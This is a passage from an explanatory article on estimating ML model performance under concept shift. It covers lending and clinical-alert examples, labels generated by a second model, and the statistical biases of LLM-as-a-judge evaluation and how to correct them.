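The inference fails if the relation between the signal and the outcome also changes. If the scheme paid everyone's first three instalments and then stopped, early missed payments would disappear even if as many borrowers defaulted as before.

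Complaints probably reveal wrongful refusals more than wrongful acceptances, because an applicant whom the lender wrongly accepted has no reason to complain. Complaints could also rise only because complaining has become easier.

Staff who override an alert may know facts missing from the model's inputs, so overrides can reveal a changed link between inputs and outcomes. But they also distort which cases have usable labels. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* addresses this by adding randomisation and treating patients with overridden alerts as unlabelled. Whether a patient has a label then depends only on the model's prediction and a random number, so the hospital can compute the right weights.

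### Labels written by another model

An organisation can also use a second model to generate the missing labels. These labels depend only on the input, so they help only if the second model draws on information about the new link between inputs and outcomes that the source data do not contain. A model trained on the lender's old loans would keep predicting a 60% default rate for low-income applicants. A language model trained on text about the repayment scheme might do better, but the lender would need real outcomes to check.

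Prospects are better when the task is to check an answer. Organisations often use one language model to judge another's output, and a strong judge may know the right answer to a question that the monitored model gets wrong. In the question-answering test by Zhang and colleagues, replacing the weakest judge with the strongest moved the average alarm from step 528 to step 461. The questions had become harder, but the right answers had not changed, so the test does not show how well a judge works under concept shift.

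*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a judge's raw verdicts usually give a biased estimate of accuracy. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A fall in true accuracy from 78% to 62% would then appear as a fall from 75% to 63%. The organisation can correct this bias if it knows the two approval rates, but estimating them takes human labels. Even when the rates are known exactly, it takes about two of this judge's verdicts to match the precision of one human label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected verdicts can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the model is right about half the time.

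The correction may not carry over from one model to another. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the judge approves their right answers equally often. But it approves 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 30% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. The judge would then rate the second model 4 percentage points higher. One experiment by Tenzer and colleagues relies on the judge being equally accurate for the two models it compares.

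Using a stronger judge reduces these biases but doesn't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and a much stronger one still changed 14.7%.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In the paper's statistical model, a correlation of 0.5 between their votes reduces this to 82%.

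LLM judges have the same identification problem as monitors. When a judge compares pairs of answers, its verdicts reflect both the quality of the answers and its own preferences about presentation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the comparisons alone cannot separate the two. Any correction depends on an assumption, which the paper proposes testing with a few trusted labels. Alternatively, it suggests showing the judge the same content in different presentations, so that any difference in its verdicts must come from the presentation.
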